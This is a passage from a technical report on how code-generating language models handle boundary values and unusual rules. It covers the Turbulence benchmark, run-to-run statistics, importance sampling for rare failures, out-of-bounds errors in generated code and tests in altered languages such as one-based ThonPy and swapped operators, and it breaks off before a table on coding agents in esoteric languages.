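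| Inconsistent generalisation | The model solves at least one instance at least once, and fails at least one instance every time | 5, 5, 5, 0 |

They regard inconsistent generalisation as the most informative category. In one example, the task is to count the rectangular blocks of exactly p numbers in a number grid. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B wrote five correct programs when p was 107 and five wrong ones when p was 111, though nothing about the task makes 111 harder than 107.

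The category is broad, however. It includes a model that solves 99 instances every time and never solves the last one, as well as a model that solves only one instance, and only once. Anyone reading a count of neighbourhoods in this category should also look at the scores.

Neither the scores nor the categories show whether a model repeats the same mistake. The five wrong programs for p = 111 all behaved differently. A model that returned the first element of the list in all five answers to the "both exclusive" prompt would also score 0 out of 5, but its answers would be much better evidence of a default answer. Honarvar and colleagues focused on consistent correctness because they were interested in safety and reliability, but consistent mistakes are at least as interesting for edge-case instructions.

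*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, reports how often all of a model's attempts at a case give the same verdict, right or wrong. Subtracting the cases where every attempt is right leaves those where the model repeats one error. A tester could find repeated errors in code by running the five programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs with those of each default answer.

### Could an instance look blocked by chance?

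Five failures in five runs do not show that a model cannot solve an instance. If the model solves it half the time and the runs are independent, the chance of five failures is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. In a neighbourhood of 100 such instances, about three will look blocked by chance, not because of their values. The table gives the figures for other success rates, assuming that every instance is equally hard.

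| Success rate per run | Chance of five failures | Expected blocked instances out of 100 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 75% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 25% | 23.7% | 23.7 | almost 100% |

A model that solves every instance half the time will therefore nearly always fall into the inconsistent generalisation category, even though it is equally good at all of them. Without further checks, the category means little for mediocre models, but it means more for strong ones. If a model gets 90% of its programs right, chance is unlikely to explain even one blocked instance.

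The simplest check is to ask the blocked questions again. If the model solves an instance half the time, it would fail all ten further runs only about once in a thousand. The tester should count only the new runs, because the first five were used to choose the instances. Comparing the instances' values also helps, since three with consecutive positions suggest a cause, while three with nothing in common are what chance would produce.

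Five successes can mislead in the same way. If the model solves an instance 87% of the time, it will still pass all five runs about half the time and be counted as consistently correct on that instance.

The calculation assumes independent runs, but at temperature 0 the five runs are nearly identical and provide little more evidence than one. If a wrong token is only slightly more likely than the right one, the model can then appear completely unable to solve the instance. For GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, stochastic failures fell from 29 neighbourhoods at the default temperature to 7 at temperature 0. The default temperature is therefore better for deciding whether a model can solve an instance at all.

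Runs at higher temperatures can also be linked. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs may share hidden conditions, such as stored data from earlier requests, and shows that this changes pass@k and pass^k even if the average success rate stays the same. In an extreme case, where one shared condition with a 50% chance of being favourable decides all five runs, all five would fail half the time, instead of about 3% of the time if the runs were independent. Spreading the runs over different days and shuffling the questions should reduce this risk.

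### Estimating rare failures

A perfect score on 100 random instances does not show that a model can solve the whole neighbourhood. A model that fails on 3% of all permitted values would still get a perfect score on such a sample about 5% of the time. Gardner and colleagues made a similar point about contrast sets, which can reveal that a model does not follow the right rule but cannot confirm that it does.

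Testing more instances makes the estimated failure rate more precise, but the number needed grows quickly as the acceptable error shrinks. If a model fails at a rate p and the tester draws n random instances, the standard error of the estimated rate (its typical distance from the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a small p, an error of ε requires about p/ε² instances. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 questions. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs. Honarvar and colleagues collected 1.32 million responses across 22 models, and say that cost kept them to 100 instances and five runs. According to Honarvar's *Turbulence-Benchmark-v2*, users of the released software can change both numbers, but they still have to pay for the responses.

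Kim and colleagues found a way to test models with fewer resources. They tested three fairly small models on templates of school mathematics problems rather than programming tasks, with about 100,000 instances per template. They counted an instance as a failure if the majority vote over several answers was wrong.

The failures were concentrated on a few values. In three examples, each with a different model and template, a single value of one blank accounted for 81% to 86% of all failures. One template describes coffee made from teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio and asks for the number of teaspoons. When the ratio contained exactly 1 cup, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct repeatedly converted the cup into teaspoons, which the problem does not call for. It seems to have defaulted to a familiar conversion.

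When failures are concentrated, a tester can ask about the suspicious values more often and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester weights each failure by P/Q, where P is the chance of drawing that instance in an even sample and Q is the chance of drawing it in the actual one.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 instances, of which 10 have boundary values, and a model fails on exactly those 10. The true failure rate is 1%. An even sample of 100 contains one failure on average, and its standard error is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Now suppose each question has a 50% chance of coming from the 10 boundary instances and otherwise comes from the other 990. Each boundary instance then has a 5% chance of selection per draw, compared with 0.1% in an even sample, so each failure gets a weight of 0.1/5, or 1/50. The model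 fails about 50 of the 100 questions, and the estimate is 50 × (1/50) / 100, or 1%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. An even sample would need roughly 10,000 questions to reach the same precision.

In this example the tester knew where to look, but Kim and colleagues had a program learn where to look, using the cross-entropy method. The program starts by sampling values evenly, collects the failures, and makes the values that occur in them more likely in the next round. After ten rounds it mixes some even sampling back in so that no value disappears completely.

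In the best case, this reduced the number of questions by a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, the same model and template showed almost no reduction, and for every other combination of model and template the factor was at most about 17. Voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic failures that the method can target. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on single answers, which Turbulence scores.

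The same savings might not appear for code, and index ranges pose a specific problem. Kim and colleagues' program learns the likely values of each blank separately, but whether two positions are consecutive depends on both. It could learn that the start is often 0, but not that the end tends to be one more than the start. A tester could get around this by replacing the template's start and end blanks with a start and a distance, so that "distance 1" becomes a single value that the program can select more often.

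The method also cannot target failures until it has found one, because a round without failures leaves the sampling unchanged. People testing edge-case instructions can often supply the first failures themselves, because they have already worked out where the default answers go wrong.

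## How models handled index ranges and other boundary values

The first Turbulence study, which Honarvar and colleagues presented at a software-testing conference in April 2025, covered five models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, Cohere's Command, and Meta's CodeLlama 7B and 13B, the last two in compressed versions that run on a laptop. The models gave 300,000 responses in total. The table shows the results at temperature 0, with the default temperature added in the last column.

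| Model | Correct programs | Perfect success | Inconsistent generalisation | Perfect failure | Inconsistent generalisation at default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.79% | 26 | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.67% | 20 | 25 | 12 | 31 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 32.73% | 2 | 33 | 25 | 50 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.95% | 1 | 36 | 23 | 45 |
| Command | 5.57% | 0 | 23 | 37 | 41 |

All columns except the first count neighbourhoods out of 60. The first study used the name "consistent failure" for inconsistent generalisation.

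The number of neighbourhoods in which a model solves some instances but not others is a poor way to rank models, because it leaves out neighbourhoods the model fails completely. GPT-4 wrote a correct program about 85% of the time, yet it had 24 of these partly solved neighbourhoods. Command had slightly fewer at temperature 0, but only because it failed 37 neighbourhoods completely.

Some of the blocked instances look ordinary. One question asks for the sum of the first p positive multiples of a given number n. At temperature 0, CodeLlama 7B solved it all five times for p = 51 and failed all five times for p = 56. The failed program added up the multiples of n that are no greater than 56. For n = 10, it returns 150 instead of 15,960. Adding up all multiples below some limit is a common beginners' exercise, so this may be a default answer, but that would not explain why this happened for p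 = 56 but not p = 51.

### Most wrong programs ran without an error

The next table shows why the oracle rejected programs in the first study, as a percentage of each model's responses at temperature 0.

| Reason | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | CodeLlama 13B | CodeLlama 7B | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output on a fixed test | 9.31 | 27.15 | 44.09 | 45.65 | 66.91 |
| Wrong output on random inputs only | 4.38 | 6.17 | 6.85 | 4.92 | 7.86 |
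| Error while running | 0.56 | 1.95 | 4.74 | 7.65 | 10.81 |
| Too much time or memory | 0.93 | 2.26 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Invalid Python or a type error | 0.03 | 0.80 | 10.75 | 8.47 | 8.82 |
| Wrong number of arguments | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 3.73 | 0.00 |

Nine in ten of GPT-4's rejected programs ran normally but returned the wrong result. For CodeLlama 7B, about seven in ten did, because it wrote more code that Python could not run.

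The wrong results had various causes. CodeLlama 7B had to find the second-largest number within a range of positions, but its program sorted the whole list before taking the range. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a function to find the prime factors of the number at index 85. The function generally works but returns an empty set when that number is 2, because it checks for `number > 2` instead of `number >= 2`. This is also a boundary error, but the boundary is in the data rather than the instruction.

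### The extended study

The 22 models in the extended study date from 2023 and 2024. The best performers on the typical neighbourhood were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for which Honarvar and colleagues report median accuracy above 0.95 at both temperatures. Most of these models' scores were close together, with interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the scores) between 0.09 and 0.21.

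They also had between 9 and 14 outliers each, meaning neighbourhoods with scores far from the rest. These outliers explain why GPT-4's overall share of correct programs at temperature 0 was only about 84%, although its median was above 95%. The model was nearly perfect on most neighbourhoods and poor on a few. A tester who saw only the overall figure might think the model gets every kind of question wrong about one time in six.

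Weaker models had more uneven scores. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had a median above 0.9 at temperature 0 but one of the widest interquartile ranges in the study. Command again ranked last, with a median of 0 at temperature 0 and 0.015 at its default temperature.

The other two scores were similar for the strongest models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the two Claude models had a median correctness potential of 0.99 or more, meaning that they solved nearly every instance in the typical neighbourhood at least once. At temperature 0, their median consistent correctness was 0.98 to 0.99. Even so, no model had perfect success in more than 27 of the 60 neighbourhoods. The number of neighbourhoods with inconsistent generalisation ranged from 19 for GPT-4o at its default temperature to 52 for CodeGemma-7B.

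Models did better on index ranges than on some other subjects. Averaged over all models and temperatures, 19.6% of results on slicing questions were perfect successes, compared with 9.8% on string questions and 7.6% on set questions. No model achieved perfect success on a question about palindromes.

### Ranges that start at 0 or have ends close together

Ranges were nevertheless a common source of wrong results. In the first study, the researchers asked CodeLlama 13B for all elements from index 55 to index 98, both inclusive. It wrote the slice `[54:99]` instead of `[55:99]`. This looks like a slip rather than a default answer, because it doesn't match any counting convention. A programmer counting from 1 would have written `[54:98]`, which has the same start as the model's slice but a different end.

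In neighbourhoods where a model got at least 90% but not all of its programs right, its errors clustered on ranges that started at 0, had equal ends, or had ends one apart. This was true of both inclusive and exclusive ranges.

The usual slices, `lst[a:b+1]` and `lst[a+1:b]`, already handle such ranges, so a model that always used them would do as well on 3 to 4 as on 3 to 40. The errors suggest that models sometimes depart from these slices when the values look unusual, and two programs from the extended study show this happening.

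Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write a function that returns all positive integers "from index 0 to index 1, both inclusive". Its function used the two elements at those positions as the limits of a numerical range and returned every whole number in that range. For `[4, 6, 8]`, it returns `[4, 5, 6]` instead of the correct `[4, 6]`. Perhaps the model made this mistake because the index range covered exactly two elements, which looked like a pair of limits. The same misreading would be unlikely with "from index 10 to index 50".

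Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was asked to write a function that adds up the divisors of a number that are "between 3 and 4, both inclusive". Its function always returns 0, but the answer for 12 is 7, because 3 and 4 both count. Honarvar and colleagues suggest that the model confused the inclusive range with the exclusive one, which contains no whole numbers. The "both exclusive" prompt is meant to provoke the opposite mistake. A model that treated every range with consecutive endpoints as empty would pass that prompt for the wrong reason, so it makes sense to test the inclusive version as well.

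Only one of the researchers' range examples clearly shows a model giving a default answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to return the positive integers from index 1 to index 7, both exclusive, but it used the slice `[1:7]` instead of `[2:7]`, following Python's convention of including the start and excluding the end. Oddly, the researchers use this case to illustrate their pattern, even though the range does not start at 0 and its ends are six apart. The model seems to have had trouble with the convention rather than the values.

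The evidence for the pattern is also only descriptive. The study does not report how many errors involved each feature or how many instances had it. The designers added some edge cases by hand, so boundary ranges were more common than in a random sample. The values that cause trouble also do not always look special. In the mathematics templates of Kim and colleagues, one model's failures centred on the fraction 2/7 and another's on an area of 35.

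### Were exclusive ranges harder?

The extended study does not report a success rate for the "both exclusive" prompt, but its results for each template give some indication of it. The study identifies templates by number and task type, and counts how many of the 44 configurations (22 models at two temperatures) fall into each category.

Only templates 1 and 2 have a label that fits a plain request for all elements between two positions. Twenty-four configurations achieved perfect success on template 1, but only one did on template 2. The next eight templates also form pairs, since they all share one label and their results alternate between good and bad. The table shows how many configurations were blocked, meaning they failed at least one instance in all five runs.

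| Pair | Blocked on the odd-numbered template | Blocked on the even-numbered template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| 3 and 4 | 21 of 44 | 44 of 44 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 of 44 | 44 of 44 |
| 7 and 8 | 16 of 44 | 44 of 44 |
| 9 and 10 | 21 of 44 | 44 of 44 |

The most likely explanation is that the odd-numbered templates ask for inclusive ranges and the even-numbered ones for exclusive ranges. This fits the published examples, which include both versions of the question about positive integers. But the study does not label the templates this way, so this is an inference. If it is right, the unusual convention made a very large difference and affected even the strongest models in the study.

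When all 44 configurations are blocked on the same template, the cause may instead be an error in the wording or the oracle for some values. Such an error cannot fully explain the results for template 2, because one configuration solved all 100 of its instances every time, so the oracle must accept correct programs for all of them. There is no such evidence for templates 4, 6, 8 and 10. The templates and complete results are public, so a tester could determine whether the wording or the oracle is wrong by reading the templates and rerunning the blocked instances against the model solution.

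### The effect of temperature

Lowering the temperature to 0 barely changed accuracy, but it made some models more consistent. Honarvar and colleagues measured the change with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a score picked at random from one group is higher than one picked from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. They treated a difference as practically meaningful if it was statistically significant and had an absolute delta of at least 0.33.

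By that standard, accuracy did not change meaningfully for any of the 22 models. Consistent correctness improved for seven, most of them small or medium-sized. Correctness potential changed only for Command. At its default temperature, its answers varied more and it solved more instances at least once.

The study's test probably understates the effect of temperature. It treats the scores at the two temperatures as unrelated groups, although both come from the same 60 neighbourhoods. A paired test, which compares each neighbourhood's scores at the two temperatures, would usually be more sensitive. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had 7 perfect successes at its default temperature and 27 at temperature 0, yet the study classes the improvement in the model's consistent correctness as small.

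The same model also had more neighbourhoods with inconsistent generalisation at temperature 0 (28 compared with 22). We would expect this if a low temperature makes both good and bad habits more rigid. The researchers recommend temperature 0 where reproducible behaviour matters, but advise users to test several settings because the benefit depends on the model. Testing several settings is the more important advice for edge-case instructions, because a default answer that a model gives only occasionally at higher temperatures can become the one it gives every time at temperature 0.

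### How old the results are

Developers have since replaced all 22 models with much stronger ones. The study also omits the best model available when the researchers ran it. They wanted to test the reasoning model o1, but OpenAI restricted access to customers in a higher usage tier than theirs, and they say the cost would have been prohibitive anyway. They also left out GitHub Copilot because a large test was impractical without programmatic access.

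There appear to be no published Turbulence results for models from 2025 or 2026, so the benchmark does not show how current models handle these questions. They may well solve nearly all of them, since the best models of 2024 already solved most. The results also lack o1, which is particularly unfortunate because a model that checks a slice on a short list before answering might avoid many of these errors.

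Honarvar and colleagues do not expect their specific findings to carry over to other models or programming languages. They see the method as the lasting contribution and compare it to a software-testing technique that finds different bugs in different programs. They also warn that 60 neighbourhoods may not represent real programming work and that the results apply only to the values they allowed.

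Models tested in a new run could have learned the answers in training, because the questions and their sample solutions are now public. The researchers prevented this in the original run by writing the questions themselves and keeping them offline until they had tested the first models. Filling the blanks with new values would help, but new templates would be safer, because a model that had memorised `lst[p1+1:p2]` from the published solution could still pass with new values.

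### Boundary errors in ordinary generated code

More recent studies use ordinary programming problems, where following common practice usually works. They measure how often models make mistakes at boundary values, but not whether models follow an unusual rule.

In the largest study, *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error while running. Seven models had written them in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest-style programming problems. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but not the newest ones available.

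In every language except Rust, the most common run-time error was an out-of-bounds access, where a program tries to use a position that does not exist. It accounted for about 60% of run-time errors in C++, half in C, 46% in Java and 28% in Rust. Rust's share was low mainly because Rust also stopped many programs for numeric overflow, which usually does not stop a program in the other languages. The share of out-of-bounds errors rose with difficulty, from about 36% on the easiest problems to 48% on the hardest.

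These are shares of the programs that crashed, so they overstate how common the errors were overall. Each model wrote five solutions per problem in each language, for a total of about 231,000 programs under the basic prompt. Of these, 5,928, or roughly 2.6%, had an out-of-bounds error. Rates differed widely between models. In Java, Qwen2.5-14B had 460 such errors in about 8,255 programs, or 5.6%, while gpt-oss-120b had 55, or 0.7%. Better models made fewer of these errors, but they were still the most common reason those models' programs crashed, and they made up between 39% and 50% of every model's run-time errors in Java.

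Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the out-of-bounds share in Java by only about 3 percentage points. When shown the error and given up to two rounds of feedback, they fully corrected fewer than one in ten run-time errors of any common type.

Nogueira and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to label the errors, so the exact shares depend on its accuracy. Its labels for run-time errors matched human labels 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. It tended to use the label "out of bounds" whenever a program stopped with an uninformative memory error, which probably inflates the figures for C and C++. Correcting for this bias did not change the main trends.

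*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the benchmark that supplied most of these programs, also includes Python. It lists out-of-bounds access among the basic and easily avoidable errors in generated code, along with missing imports and integer overflow. The two studies share most of their data, so neither independently confirms the other. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) looked for tasks that six models all failed. It found only two in MBPP, a set of introductory Python problems, but 76 in the harder BigCodeBench-Hard, where mishandled edge cases were one of four recurring patterns in the failures.

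Counting crashes misses most of the errors that Turbulence detects. Nogueira and colleagues excluded programs that ran but returned a wrong result, because judging those requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. In the extended Turbulence study, about 32% of responses returned a wrong result, and only 0.12% stopped with a run-time error. Part of the reason is that Python accepts negative list indices. One Java program in the 2026 study reads position `i-2` of an array when `i` is 1, and Java stops it because position −1 does not exist. In Python, the same expression returns the last element of the list, and the program continues with the wrong number.

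## Changing the rules of the programming language

The "both exclusive" prompt is an unusual request within ordinary Python. A tester can also change the language itself, for example by stating in the prompt that list indices start at 1 or that `+` means subtraction. The model then has to write a program in the altered language or work out what a given program does under the new rules. These rules are part of the specification, and the default answer is the one that would be correct in ordinary Python.

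This variant is harder because the changed rule usually applies many times in one program, and a single mistake can make the result wrong. If a model applies the rule correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will make no mistakes in only about 36% of programs that use the rule 20 times.

### What has to stay the same

The tester gives the model the same task under the ordinary and the altered rules and compares the scores. A drop is evidence of habit only if the altered task is no harder in itself. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, put this formally. They treat a task as a function

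f_w : X → Y,

where x in X is an input, y in Y is the correct output, and w is the "world", meaning the conditions under which the task takes place. If the task is to run a program, x is the program, y is what it prints, and w contains the rules of the language. The default world is the one that most texts assume, and a counterfactual world departs from it. The model's answer is

h(f, w, x) = the y′ with the highest P(y′ | description of f and x, description of w).

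If f is about equally hard in both worlds, they attribute a lower score in the counterfactual world to overfitting, by which they mean that the model has learned a procedure that works only under the default conditions.

Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Wu and colleagues also test addition in number bases other than 10. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, so someone could argue that either is harder than base 10. They concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

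The prompts for the original and altered languages should also match. An altered language needs an explanation, which makes the prompt longer and can affect the score even when it contains nothing new. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving models a complete set of formal rules for a small C-like language in which every symbol had its usual meaning. On short programs, the rules changed accuracy by between −21 and +16 percentage points, depending on the model. A tester who explains only the altered language would count this effect as part of the drop in accuracy.

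### Swapped function names

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, calling `len` prints a value and calling `print` returns its length. To print the length of `x`, a programmer must write `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from public Python projects, each of which had a description and used at least two built-in functions. They preceded each function with a line that swapped two of the built-ins. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to two versions of the function's body, the original and one with the two names exchanged to match the swap. The two versions differ only in those names, so their length, topic and difficulty are nearly the same.

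Every model gave the original, now incorrect, body the higher probability, so accuracy was zero. In three families of models trained mainly on ordinary text (GPT-3, InstructGPT and OPT), larger models gave the incorrect body a higher relative probability. But the trend was flat for CodeGen, a family trained on code, and unclear for FLAN-T5. OpenAI's Codex models seemed to improve with size, but there were only two of them.

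This method does not let a model reason before it answers. The researchers therefore showed chat models both versions in one message and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two Claude models of the time chose correctly in 10–18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%. A model that had merely failed to understand the swap would have scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so a score under 4% means that the models systematically favoured the wrong version.

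### A Python that counts from 1

Wu and colleagues tested language models' programming with ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that indexing starts at 1. They chose this rule because indexing also starts at 1 in real languages such as MATLAB and R. A model's training data therefore includes the convention, though not in code that looks like Python.

They asked models both to run ThonPy programs and to write them, using HumanEval, the collection of short Python problems. For example, a function that returns the second-smallest number in a list can use `sorted(lst)[1]` in Python but needs `sorted(lst)[2]` in ThonPy. On `[7, 4, 9]`, the ThonPy version returns 7. If a model fell back on the Python version, its code would return 4, the smallest number. A test on `[4, 4, 9]` would miss this mistake because the two smallest numbers are equal, so both versions return 4 in ThonPy.

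A model cannot handle one-based indexing correctly by subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets. Wu and colleagues point out that this fails for dictionaries, which look up values by key rather than by position. If a dictionary stores a value under the key 1, `d[1]` returns that value in both the original language and the altered one, and a model that read it as `d[0]` would look up the wrong key. The prompt must also specify how slices, negative positions and functions that return positions behave, or the altered language will be ambiguous.

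A model might fail in ThonPy only because it overlooked the sentence about counting from 1. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer still depends on the altered rule. They define the check as a second task g with a discriminating input x′, meaning one for which g gives different outputs under the original and altered rules. One check asks what `print("qrstu"[4])` prints, which is `u` in Python and `t` in ThonPy. A model that answers `t` has registered the rule, so if it fails on longer programs, the problem is in applying the rule.

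The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all from 2023. Across its 11 tasks, which also included chess and music, the models scored consistently lower under the altered conditions, though usually better than guessing. Asking them to think step by step did not remove the gap. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks. In programming, some models failed the check under the altered rule but could answer the same kind of question in ordinary Python. Wu and colleagues take that as a further sign of overfitting, but it also makes those models' failures on the main task harder to interpret.

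On addition, the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. How often a convention occurs in text seems to have mattered more than how similar it is to the default. Putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases but did not close it.

Wu and colleagues explain that such tests can underestimate or overestimate a model. They underestimate it when the altered task is harder for reasons other than habit. To find a note of a well-known melody in an unusual key, for instance, a musician may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. The tests overestimate a model when the altered condition is more common in its training data than the tester believes, or when the model can translate the question back into the default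 world and answer it there. In ThonPy, a model may also fail the comprehension check even though it understood the rule, because `print("qrstu"[4])` is itself a small program that the model can execute incorrectly.

### Why compare swapped operators with new symbols?

Performance can drop under altered rules for two reasons. The model may do worse with any unfamiliar rules because it has to look up each one in the prompt and cannot rely on what it learned in training. Or its training may interfere, so that it still treats `+` as addition after the prompt has redefined it. The ThonPy results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

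Thimmaiah and colleagues altered their C-like language in two ways to separate the effects of unfamiliarity and interference. In one version, familiar operators exchanged meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, and so on. In the other, rare characters from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. Both versions require a model to use the supplied rules, but the rare characters have no usual meaning in code that could draw it towards a particular wrong answer. The drop in performance from the usual symbols to the new ones therefore measures the effect of unfamiliarity, and any further drop with swapped operators measures interference from their usual meanings.

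The comparison is not quite even because the new symbols replace both operators and keywords such as `while`, but the swap leaves keywords unchanged. Models also split the rare characters into several tokens, which raised the median length of the short programs from 81 tokens to 142. Both differences make the new symbols harder, so the method is more likely to understate interference than to exaggerate it.

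The researchers wrote the rules in two styles. Small-step rules break a calculation into its smallest steps, while rules in the K framework cover more at a time. Before the main test, they asked models to match rules with plain-English descriptions to check that the models could read the notation. Most models made almost no mistakes.

The main task was to give the final value of every variable after a program ran. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 11 models on 162 short, human-written programs.

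| Model | K rules: usual | swapped | new symbols | Small-step rules: usual | swapped | new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

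Under the K rules, unfamiliarity lowered o3-mini's score by 16 points (from 100 to 84), and interference lowered it by another 43 (from 84 to 41). Interference hardly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The other models followed the same rules much better with new symbols than with swapped operators, so their failures with swapped operators do not come from a general inability to follow formal rules.

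QwQ 32B's results show why it is risky to test a model with only one version of a prompt. With swapped operators, the model scored 71% under the K rules and 7% under the small-step rules, although the operators had the same new meanings in both.

Step-by-step reasoning helped with unfamiliar notation but not with familiar operators whose meanings had been swapped. Under the K rules, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 26% to 78% with the usual symbols and from 8% to 38% with new ones. With swapped operators, accuracy fell from 6% to 2%. Presumably the model traced the programs more carefully but still gave the operators their usual meanings.

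### Longer programs

The short programs had a median of 19 lines. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used programs that a language model translated from contest solutions (median 106 lines) and programs that a generator assembled at random (median 794 lines). Here are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on all three kinds, with the K score first and the small-step score second.

| Programs | Usual symbols | Swapped operators | New symbols |
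|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 100, 99 | 97, 98 | 94, 100 |
| Translated | 94, 94 | 85, 87 | 91, 93 |
| Randomly generated | 69, 69 | 26, 39 | 49, 47 |

The best model was thus no longer immune to swapped operators on the largest programs. Run length doesn't seem to explain this, even though a longer run gives a model more chances to lapse. The translated and generated programs take about the same number of steps to run (medians of 180 and 190), yet Gemini lost only 7 to 9 points to the swap on the translated ones. The generated programs stand out for how much text they contain and how heavily their variables depend on one another. A statistical analysis in the paper also points to size and data flow as the main sources of difficulty in both sets.

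The generated programs look nothing like code a person would write, and Gemini got nearly a third of them wrong even with the usual symbols. The results are good evidence that a model can follow an altered rule in a short program but fail to apply it in a large one. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practical work.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models for a record of each run, listing every rule applied and every intermediate value. Only four models produced any correct records, and the best score was 35%. Yet Gemini did no worse on this task with altered rules than with the usual ones. The task therefore seems to be hard because the answers are long, and it shows little about whether models rely on habit.

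### When the altered rule hardly affects the answer

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, and its results seem at first to reverse the finding about interference. It uses a simpler task, so that models do not fail merely because the answer is long. A model had to predict whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if it stopped, name the rule it had broken.

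The researchers started from 491 valid programs from the earlier study and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero, and an undeclared variable. They again compared the usual symbols, swapped operators and new symbols, but this time chose new symbols that are each one token long. They tested only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families.

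On the short programs written by people, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with new symbols. Taken at face value, this means unfamiliarity was the bigger problem.

Another possible explanation is the design of the task. The swap changes the meaning of only some symbols, and just one of the five faults involves any of them. A faulty line such as `a = (3045 / 0)` becomes `a = (3045 * 0)` in the swapped language, where `*` means division. A model that treats `*` as multiplication predicts that the line will run successfully. The other four faults involve the remainder sign, `break`, `continue` and undeclared variables, and the swap leaves the rules for these unchanged.

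A model that ignored the swap could therefore still be right about the valid programs and four of the five faults. These make up five sixths of the collection, so it could score about 83%. With swapped operators, no model in the study scored above 81% on any set of programs. The three best models had scored 97–99% on the short programs with the usual symbols, but fell to 71–81%. These scores are roughly what we would expect if the models had ignored the swap. Marinov and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they report that models became worse at spotting division by zero when the operators were swapped.

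The new symbols, by contrast, also replaced `break`, `continue` and `while`, and the models' accuracy fell most on the faults that involve those keywords. So the difference between the two drops is not a fair measure of interference against unfamiliarity. The earlier task was better suited to that comparison, because almost every operator affects the final values and a model that ignored the swap would get nearly everything wrong.

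Even so, the two strongest models in the follow-up lost more points with swapped operators than with new symbols. Under the K rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 22 points with swapped operators and 1 with new symbols. Under the small-step rules, it lost 27 and 10. Ministral 3 14B showed the same pattern when told to reason step by step. Weaker models have trouble with unfamiliar symbols in general, which can hide the effect of habit.

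### Agents in languages they hardly know

Real but rare programming languages test the effect of unfamiliarity largely on its own, because models have few habits to overcome in them. Unfamiliarity alone can make models fail completely. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on Form, a little-used language for symbolic algebra. On one set of tasks, no model wrote a valid program without documentation, not even the largest, which had 756 billion parameters. On another set, closer to general symbolic programming, the best model completed 47% of the tasks.

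Those models had no manual. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) studied models that could experiment. They tested six coding agents, which are models with tools for editing files and running code, on four languages that programmers had invented as curiosities. In Brainfuck, for example, a program uses a handful of one-character commands to move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid.

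Each agent worked through the same 80 problems in each language. The problems were standard exercises, such as sorting whole numbers, that models solve almost perfectly in Python, so the difficulty came mostly from the language. An agent could run its programs any number of times and had three attempts to pass six hidden tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

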